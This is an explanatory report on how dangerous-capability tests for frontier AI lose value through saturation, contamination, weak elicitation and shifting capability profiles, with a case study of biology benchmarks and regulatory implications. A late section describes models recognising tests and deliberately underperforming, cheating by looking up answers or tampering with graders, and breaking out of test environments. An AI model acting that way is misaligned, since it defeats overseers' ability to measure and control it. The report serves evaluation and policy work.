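# How tests for dangerous AI capabilities go out of date, and what that means for rules that rely on them

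## What are dangerous-capability tests, and how do they get into rules?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, called frontier models, usually before release. Government institutes and independent groups run them too. Testers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models acting dangerously by themselves, including doing AI research without people.

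Models acquire dangerous capabilities through training, without developers designing each one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observed in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and that sometimes they still don't know after testing. A lawmaker who wants stricter duties for dangerous models than for harmless ones therefore needs some kind of test, and a published score looks like a convenient way to separate the two.

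### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is a fixed list of questions. The model answers them, and software grades the answers and gives a percentage score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. LAB-Bench, for instance, covers practical biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers the troubleshooting of virology experiments. Good questions take experts and money to write. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, put the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimated VCT's at $0.4 million. Once automated benchmarks exist, a company can use them to compare a new model with older ones within days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

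Benchmarks only weakly resemble real harm. A model that answers a question about a laboratory procedure has not carried out the procedure or shown that it could guide a beginner through it. Benchmarks also leave out obstacles an attacker would face, such as restricted access to hazardous materials.

Question sets have two further problems, contamination and saturation. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, or when the model can access them during the test, which inflates its score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that close paraphrases of the questions, and not only word-for-word copies, leak into training data. Saturation occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Other kinds of test can saturate too, but question sets have done so fastest.

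In an agent task, the model has to act, using tools that let it run a command, read the result and try again. The usual cyber version is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that require ten or more years of experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. For autonomy, testers set models to repair faults in real software or to solve research-engineering problems that human experts have also attempted. These tasks are closer to real harm than a quiz is, but still not very close. In *Cyber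 Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) described capture-the-flag exercises as too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent defenders' monitoring.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to measure a model's ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to finish. A long run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The range is easier to attack than a well-guarded company because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI introduced a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s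 hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, while the median successful attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the part of an adversary and try to get dangerous help out of the model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it. They can follow up a promising answer and notice things that no question-writer anticipated, but their time makes the method slower and more expensive than a benchmark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes these exercises because they end as soon as harmful content appears and their reports rarely include what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search. This matters for policy because a red team can show that a model gives alarming answers without showing that it makes anyone more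 dangerous.

In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into a group with an AI model and a group without one, give both the same task, and measure the difference. The largest such laboratory study is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices spend eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks related to building a virus, half with AI models and half with only the internet. The study cost $1.9 million, no more than a good question set, but it took four people more than a year. METR concluded that skilled staff are scarcer than money. Four new frontier models came out while the study was running.

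Even an uplift study measures the risk of real harm only indirectly. It can overestimate that risk because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to supply. If participants use the model badly, the study can also underestimate the risk. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. A trial with novices also does not show how much a model could help a team of experts, who are much harder to recruit.

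The main drawback of realistic tests is that they take time, which developers lack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that realistic tests in areas bearing on national security may create security risks. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get less time, along with restricted access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes a sequence in which developers start with benchmarks, then test particular skills without which an attack would fail (up to a couple of weeks), and simulate a whole attack only if the earlier tests are inconclusive. It suggests running the simulations periodically because they are too laborious to repeat for every model.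 Most release decisions therefore have to rely on the quicker tests.

### The rule-out argument

A low score on a quiz can be used to justify releasing a model. The reasoning is that a model that cannot answer questions about virology can hardly help anyone build a virus. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 news article in Transformer, Lawrence Chan of METR explained that AI companies were implicitly relying on this reasoning. A test used in this way is a rule-out test, meaning that a low score is treated as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

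Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out the procedure. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safer or easier stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the model or adds safeguards. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe. The underlying argument is short:

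1. If the model could do the dangerous task, it could do the proxy task.
2. The model cannot do the proxy task.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do the dangerous task.

This reasoning is sound when a model fails the proxy task, but passing doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous one. Plenty of people who could pass a virology exam could not make a weapon. A rule-out test is therefore useful only while models fail it, and a saturated test supports no conclusion about safety either way.

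The premises usually get less support than they need. Evaluators have to identify every relevant route to harm, because a proxy for one route is no evidence about another. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might manage this for human attackers, with help from experts, but see no way to do it for a model acting alone, which might find routes that people miss.

The first premise also requires that success at the proxy be *necessary* for success at the real thing. That requirement fails if there is a shortcut the test designers did not anticipate, or if an attacker combines tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators typically test models one at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for execution. A model's capability profile, the pattern of what it does well and badly, also need not follow the order in which people tend to acquire skills, which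 test designers roughly assume. The profile can change between generations in ways an old test does not measure. A model that learns to operate a computer may need a new test even if it looks weaker than its predecessor on the old ones.

The second premise relies on inferring that a model cannot do something because it did not do it in a test. That inference depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which first exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Sometimes more computing alone improves results. AISI found that letting models process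 100 million tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) instead of 10 million improved results on its cyber ranges by up to 59 percent. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and could then underperform on purpose.

Rule-out tests often have to cover future models too, because companies test at intervals and keep training in between. Companies therefore need to test for an early-warning skill that reliably appears before the dangerous one, with a long enough gap for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart found no way to predict the size of that gap or show that it exists.

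In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) drew the stronger conclusion that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. But the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes tests meant to find the upper limit of a harmful capability using every available technique.

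Barnett and Thiergart are logically right that no list of failed attempts proves the next one will fail, but those failures are still evidence. A decision to release a model rests on probabilities, and a model that falls far short on an easy task, after a determined effort to help it, will probably not soon succeed at a hard one. Barnett and Thiergart concede something like this for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting results out of the model. Evaluators can gain that advantage by, for example, testing a version without safety training. They lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download and modify. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the strong conclusion looks much harder to escape.

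The rule-out argument was reasonable because models were far below a worrying level. That gap has since narrowed. By early 2025 models were outscoring human experts on biology benchmarks, and in August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the top cyber category in its safety policy, for its forthcoming Astra model.

### From test to rule

A test can gain legal weight in several ways. Legislators can name it in a statute or an annex, so that a score above a set threshold brings new duties. A standards body can write it into a technical standard that the law refers to. A government body can run tests itself and choose them as it goes along, as AISI does. A law can require developers to run tests but let them choose which ones. Or a company can put its tests into a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a law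 can then require the company to follow it.

Rules that rely on tests differ in who has to act when a test goes out of date. A test-naming rule is one whose legal effect depends on a particular test, score or numerical threshold. If the test saturates, the rule stops working as intended until whoever wrote it changes it. A process rule requires a developer to test and report but leaves the choice of tests open. The developer can then replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature, but it can also pick a test that suits it.

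Most statutes on frontier AI rely on developers' own choice of tests or on company frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks and compared them with the legal texts. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither passage names a benchmark, but the European one still calls for a rule-out argument, because a developer needs some evidence that its model has not reached the higher tier.

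The risk of a law relying on an obsolete test therefore lies partly in rules that people are still proposing or drafting. A test score can also enter the law through a company's own policy. Most company frameworks state their thresholds in words, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon, but METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks instead. If a law requires a company to comply with its own framework, a benchmark score in that framework can bind the company until it revises the document, even though no legislator chose the test.

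## How does a test stop telling us anything?

A test score is informative only if models with a dangerous capability tend to score differently from models without it. That difference can disappear if models without the capability start to score high, or if models with it score low. The first can happen because the test is only a proxy for the dangerous task. The following example uses invented numbers.

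Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have the capability. On a new test, 95 percent of capable models score high, and so do 10 percent of incapable ones. So 19 capable and 8 incapable models score high, and a high score raises the probability that a model is capable from 20 percent to 19 in 27, or about 70 percent. Now suppose that models in general get better at this kind of question, until 90 percent of incapable models score high too. The high scorers then include 72 incapable models, and the probability that a high scorer is capable falls to 19 in 91, or about 21 percent, which is barely higher than the 20 percent we would estimate without the test.

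Rule-out tests use low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are capable, and that 72 of the 80 incapable models score low. If only one of the capable models scores low, then a model with a low score has a 1 in 73 chance of being capable, or about 1.4 percent. If poor elicitation makes half of the capable models score low, the chance is 10 in 82, or about 12 percent. A developer who didn't know about the poor elicitation would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

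### Saturation

Saturation pushes scores up, and the scores are usually correct, because the models really have learned to answer the questions. But any test covers a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero, so the test cannot distinguish them. Nor can it distinguish good models from excellent ones when both score at the top.

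The most systematic study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 widely used language benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The study counts 0.7 or above as high saturation, which means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

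The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counted as if it had 100. This makes the scores look less certain and the benchmarks more saturated. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore good evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

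The index also doesn't distinguish between leading models bunched at the top of the scale and leading models bunched at the bottom. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models are indistinguishable without being near the ceiling. This distinction is very important for safety tests, because a rule-out test on which every model scores near zero may be working perfectly.

An evaluator can notice saturation fairly easily by comparing the spread of the top scores with the error in them, but few people who publish benchmark results make this comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

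### Contamination

Contamination also raises scores, but in this case the scores overstate what the model can do. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on ordinary data mixed with three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average than the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. On one set of competition mathematics problems, its score rose from about 22 to 40 percent.

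Evaluators usually look for contamination by rewording the questions. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably memorised it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried this method on models that another team had contaminated on purpose. Leaking the test questions widened the gap between scores on the original and reworded questions by almost 19 points, while models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such gap. They then compared 47 publicly released models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The models ranked almost identically on the original and reworded questions, and none moved by more than three places.

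Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly raises all models' scores together. That is reassuring if a test is only used to find the best model, but much less so if a fixed score serves as a threshold, since a general rise could put every model over it. The models they studied were also fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and none of the four benchmarks tests a dangerous capability.

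A model can also pass a rewording check when its training has inflated its score. Xiao and Cheng's check missed a model that had trained on the reworded questions. They caught it only by comparing its answers with those to a third set of questions, newly generated and never published, which the other team had also supplied. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training material that matches a test question in content but not in wording, which standard filters miss because they search for matching text. Training on it also improved scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, so the models had learned the test more than the subject. *CleanScore* (2026) adds that a model may be unaffected by rewording and still benefit from having trained on many problems with the same structure.

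Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping test questions secret blocks only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model. A secret question may be based on a published article in the model's training data. It may ask the model to predict something that happened before its training ended. Or it may be new but follow a familiar template, so that the model can recognise the pattern without doing the intended reasoning.

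Finally, a model with tools may get the answer during the test itself. It may find the answer in a file that the testers left behind, look it up on the web, or break out of the test environment to reach it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes cases of web search by how much the search reveals. The model may find a page that only names the benchmark, part of the question's context, or the question and answer together, in which case it only has to copy the answer.

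Angulo and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a benchmark as permanently free of this kind of contamination, because the contamination depends on what a particular model did in a particular run. Evaluators have to read the transcripts, looking for web addresses the model visited or reasoning that shows it found the answer without working it out. If a model might have escaped the test environment, they also need to monitor the boundary separately, because the transcript may be unreliable.

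### Better elicitation

Weak elicitation lowers scores. It can also make an old result misleading even if the model hasn't changed, because people later find better tools for the model or can afford to run it for longer.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the number of tokens that models needed to solve cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A test with a fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model finished AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

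AISI also estimated how long a cyber task, measured by the time a human would need, a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. For the best recent models this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the larger budget made progress look about 60 percent faster. An evaluator who kept the small budget for consistency would have underestimated the newest models most.

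The gain depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the full AISI paper, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models had far more tokens than testers typically allow and could submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and by about the same on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores barely changed on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

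Feedback may explain part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 15 points when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 8 points when it did not. A model used for hacking can often check whether an attack has worked. A model giving advice on laboratory work may get no feedback for weeks, so the cyber results may not apply to biology.

An evaluator can detect weak elicitation by running the same test at several budgets and plotting the scores. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a time limit or poor software can also produce one. Readers can rarely check any of this from published results. Angulo and colleagues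 found that only 13 percent of the documents they audited reported the elicitation budget, though this figure is rough because their coders often disagreed about how to classify a document. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing set-up.

### A new capability profile

When a new generation of models has different strengths and weaknesses from earlier ones, an old test's score can understate or overstate the danger. The score may stay low while models develop a dangerous skill the test doesn't measure, or it may rise because of skills that have little to do with the danger.

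AI abilities are uneven enough to make this a practical worry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly only half the time, compared with 90 percent for humans. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

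A low total score can also mislead readers about which skill a model lacks. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could not finish "Cooling Tower", a cyber range about attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, as AISI pointed out.

This is the hardest problem to notice, because it doesn't show in the score. Comparing successive models task by task helps a little, since an odd pattern of successes and failures suggests that the profile has changed. Finding a skill that the test leaves out requires new tests or experts who explore freely. But replacing tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, describes the result as a moving battery, in which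 the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing.

### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A model lowers its score on a test of dangerous capabilities if it recognises the test and deliberately holds back, and raises its score if it cheats. Cheating includes looking up the answers and tampering with the grading. Angulo and colleagues distinguish these by asking whether the model learned something about the answer or changed what the scorer does with the answer it gave. Better isolation helps against looking up answers, and a better-designed scorer helps against tampering.

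Evaluators can catch much cheating by reading transcripts. They cannot rely on telling the model not to cheat, since that assumes the good behaviour they need to verify. Holding back is harder to detect because a model that won't do a task gets the same score as one that can't. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also compare how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching with how it behaves when it thinks nobody is, as in some of the studies that Ulurmak and Kurban review. A model good enough at recognising tests could defeat that comparison too.

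### How long benchmarks last

Most evidence about how long tests last concerns ordinary benchmarks, which are more numerous and better documented than dangerous-capability evaluations. Stanford HAI concludes that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months, although its report also says that harder tests often stay useful for a few years. Its main example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains of 49 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 67 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

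Benchmark builders report similar experiences in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast discussion from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The host estimated that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, cited GPQA as a success because it lasted about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025. It needed experts to write the questions and other experts to check them. His colleague Tom Adamczewski built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, and many of the tasks he created early in the project had saturated before he could release it.

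Age alone predicts saturation less well than these stories suggest. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55 percent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. When they analysed several properties together in a statistical model, age did predict saturation, as did the number of questions, with larger tests holding up better. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer. Hiding the questions made no measurable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

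These were also benchmarks that developers still used. Many others fall out of use before anyone can study them. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 benchmarks, only about half had results from three or more points in time, according to figures reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026).

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper from May 2026, offer an economic model of why benchmarks wear out. They treat a score as a signal of a model's true quality:

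score = quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias includes the effects of contamination and of tuning a model to the benchmark. Validity measures how well the benchmark separates the best current models. If validity halves, the noise doubles, and the same score is weaker evidence of quality.

Saturation makes estimates of quality noisy, even though scores near the ceiling hardly vary. Suppose that near the ceiling a 10-point improvement in quality raises the score by only 1 point. A 1-point error in the score then becomes a 10-point error in the estimate of quality.

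In the model, validity is the sum of what each question contributes. A question contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and less if models have already seen it or developers have tuned for it. As models improve, the easy questions stop contributing, which leaves a shrinking set of hard ones. Replacing the hard questions takes experts who can still write ones the best models can't answer. Esposito and Zhang argue that such experts are scarce, so each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. They also expect companies to spend too little on good benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to others.

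The account of fading signal is convincing, and it fits the finding that larger, expert-written tests last longer. The argument about costs is weaker, because Esposito and Zhang assume rather than derive that costs rise ever faster. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. After adjusting for credentials and experience, they found that the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult work pays better, but not how the cost of a benchmark changes as models improve. AI can also help to build benchmarks, and Adamczewski guessed that it had roughly doubled his speed.

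Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark owners keep the live questions secret but publish their methods for writing questions, checking for contamination and retiring old questions. Secrecy would slow the decline but not stop it, because contamination can also happen in other ways.

### What a saturated test can still show

Burnham thinks the worry about saturation has gone too far. He argues that even a benchmark that models master on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can reflect well on a benchmark, since near-perfect scores on a valid test may simply mean that models have the skill it measures.

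They are right about the skill the test measures, and a government would want to know that models have it. But success at a proxy task does not show whether a model can do the dangerous one. In the illustrative example, the saturated test showed that 91 of 100 models could do the proxy task, but it gave almost no help in finding the 20 that had the dangerous capability.

A saturated test can also sort weaker models, such as small or older ones that have not reached the ceiling. In the same example, nine models score low on the saturated test, and only one of them is capable. A low score therefore still lowers the probability that a model is capable from 20 percent to about 11 percent. This gives some reassurance, but much less than the new test did, where a low score lowered the probability to 1 percent.

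Old tests can also help compare models across generations. Ho and colleagues built a statistical method that combines many benchmarks into one scale, using easy tests to place weak models and hard tests to place strong ones. But the scale measures general ability, so two models at the same point on it may have very different strengths and weaknesses, and only one may have the dangerous capability.

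## What happened to the biological tests?

In biology, AI companies came to rely on three public question sets: WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Researchers published them between March 2024 and April 2025, and by the summer of 2025 models were outscoring human experts on most of this material. Anthropic and OpenAI then strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models could help someone build a biological weapon, although neither company had shown that its model could do so.

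### Three question sets

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They designed the questions to measure how much of this knowledge a model has and to let researchers check whether "unlearning" techniques had removed it. Because the questions would be public, the team cut whatever experts considered sensitive, which left topics close to the dangerous ones. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

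The same two models, both fairly small and free to download, scored 65.5 and 76.3 percent on WMDP's public biology questions, where guessing would give 25. The test therefore left little room for higher scores even when it was new. Ho and Berg (2025) judged it largely saturated by June 2025 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They took their baseline for human experts from a RAND study that appeared the year after the test. On that evidence, models passed the experts within 15 months of the test's release.

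FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biologists, released LAB-Bench in July 2024 to test whether models could be useful research assistants, not to measure danger. AI companies borrowed the parts that seemed closest to practical laboratory work. One was ProtocolQA, in which the model has to find an error that the question-writer put into a laboratory procedure. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) recall in *LABBench2* that ProtocolQA was very difficult for models at first. By June 2025, 11 months after the release, Ho and Berg counted LAB-Bench as largely saturated too.

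Models do better on some parts of LAB-Bench than on others. They have passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, which tests planning of genetic-engineering experiments, although Laurent and colleagues warn that the human score has known weaknesses. Questions that require looking things up in biological databases remain hard. Scores also depend on the answer format. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and in 2026 it reported a score of 43.8 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex, against 54 percent for experts. LABBench2, the official successor, has more than 1,900 tasks and largely drops multiple choice. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the original. Some of that drop may be because LABBench2 is more realistic in other ways, but models probably owed some of their earlier success to having the right answer among the choices.

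SecureBio, a biosecurity group, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations designed VCT to be a harder test. OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) recorded their results that April. The troubleshooting questions draw on knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must pick out every correct one. Someone guessing on a question with four statements would have a one in 16 chance of being right. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties.

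A model that could beat the experts' score was available at least four months before the test came out. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT results, lists 35 percent for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 44 percent for o3, from April 2025.

Scores have risen only gradually since then. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0 percent, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for the next OpenAI model. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview was 57.4 percent, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's published results. Different testers produced these figures, so small gaps between them mean little. The best models still miss more than 40 percent of the questions, so VCT has not saturated and can still track progress. But it cannot serve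 as a rule-out test for frontier models, because they all do at least as well as human experts.

### What the scores say about weapons

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations by June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. As far as they could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject. They concluded that the public benchmarks were "essentially entirely saturated", which slightly overstates their finding, since they had made an exception for VCT.

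They took low scores as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but considered high scores highly ambiguous. They found VCT the most informative because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and they compared WMDP to a science quiz. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct version of the procedure.

The companies' private tests might have filled the gap, but Ho and Berg could not tell what most of them measured. One example was Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, which puts the threshold at 125 percent, and Anthropic did not publish the scale that would explain this figure. Yet *What do model reports say about their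 ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts Anthropic's report on Claude 4 among the most detailed that developers had released.

Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons raise two objections that none of these tests fully resolves. Building a weapon takes manual skills that people learn by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg partly accepted both points, but replied that virologists do not single out manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. Overall, they thought the evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build a bioweapon was weak, but that nobody could rule out the possibility.

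That is a reasonable conclusion about one model. Across a series of models, though, if high scores are ambiguous and every new model scores high, nobody will be able to rule out the danger for any later model, whatever happens to the real risk. A company could then use the results to justify switching safeguards on, but could never use them to justify switching safeguards off.

### Precaution in 2025

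Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of its safety framework for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 requires better protection against theft of the model's weights, and filters that block help with such weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *AI and biological risk*, a review of the evidence, notes that in Anthropic's own trial the model gave novices meaningful help but fell short of the fivefold threshold.

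In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level in its framework that requires stronger safeguards before release. It also said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, and they were probably right, given how much harm a mistake could do. But filters that stop dangerous biology also stop some legitimate biology, and by 2026 Anthropic was running a programme to give vetted life scientists a version with looser filters.

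### What the 2026 system cards use

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's 2026 cards divide chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

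*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic now assumes its best models can help novices, so it concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. It runs trials with people and sets computational tasks in which a model must predict how biological sequences will behave, and tests like these can still distinguish between models. The human baseline is much harder to beat than an average virologist. *Section 2* reports that on one of the computational tasks, Mythos Preview scored on average above the 75th percentile of top American specialists in machine learning for biology, but did not consistently match the 90th. In a separate virology trial, people working with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

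OpenAI's 2025 exception has become routine. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI also lets SecureBio examine models before release. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so the group increasingly relies on other methods. In one agent task, models must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82 percent of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's scientists also question the models at length. Three of the scientists spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5 for SecureBio's report on that model.

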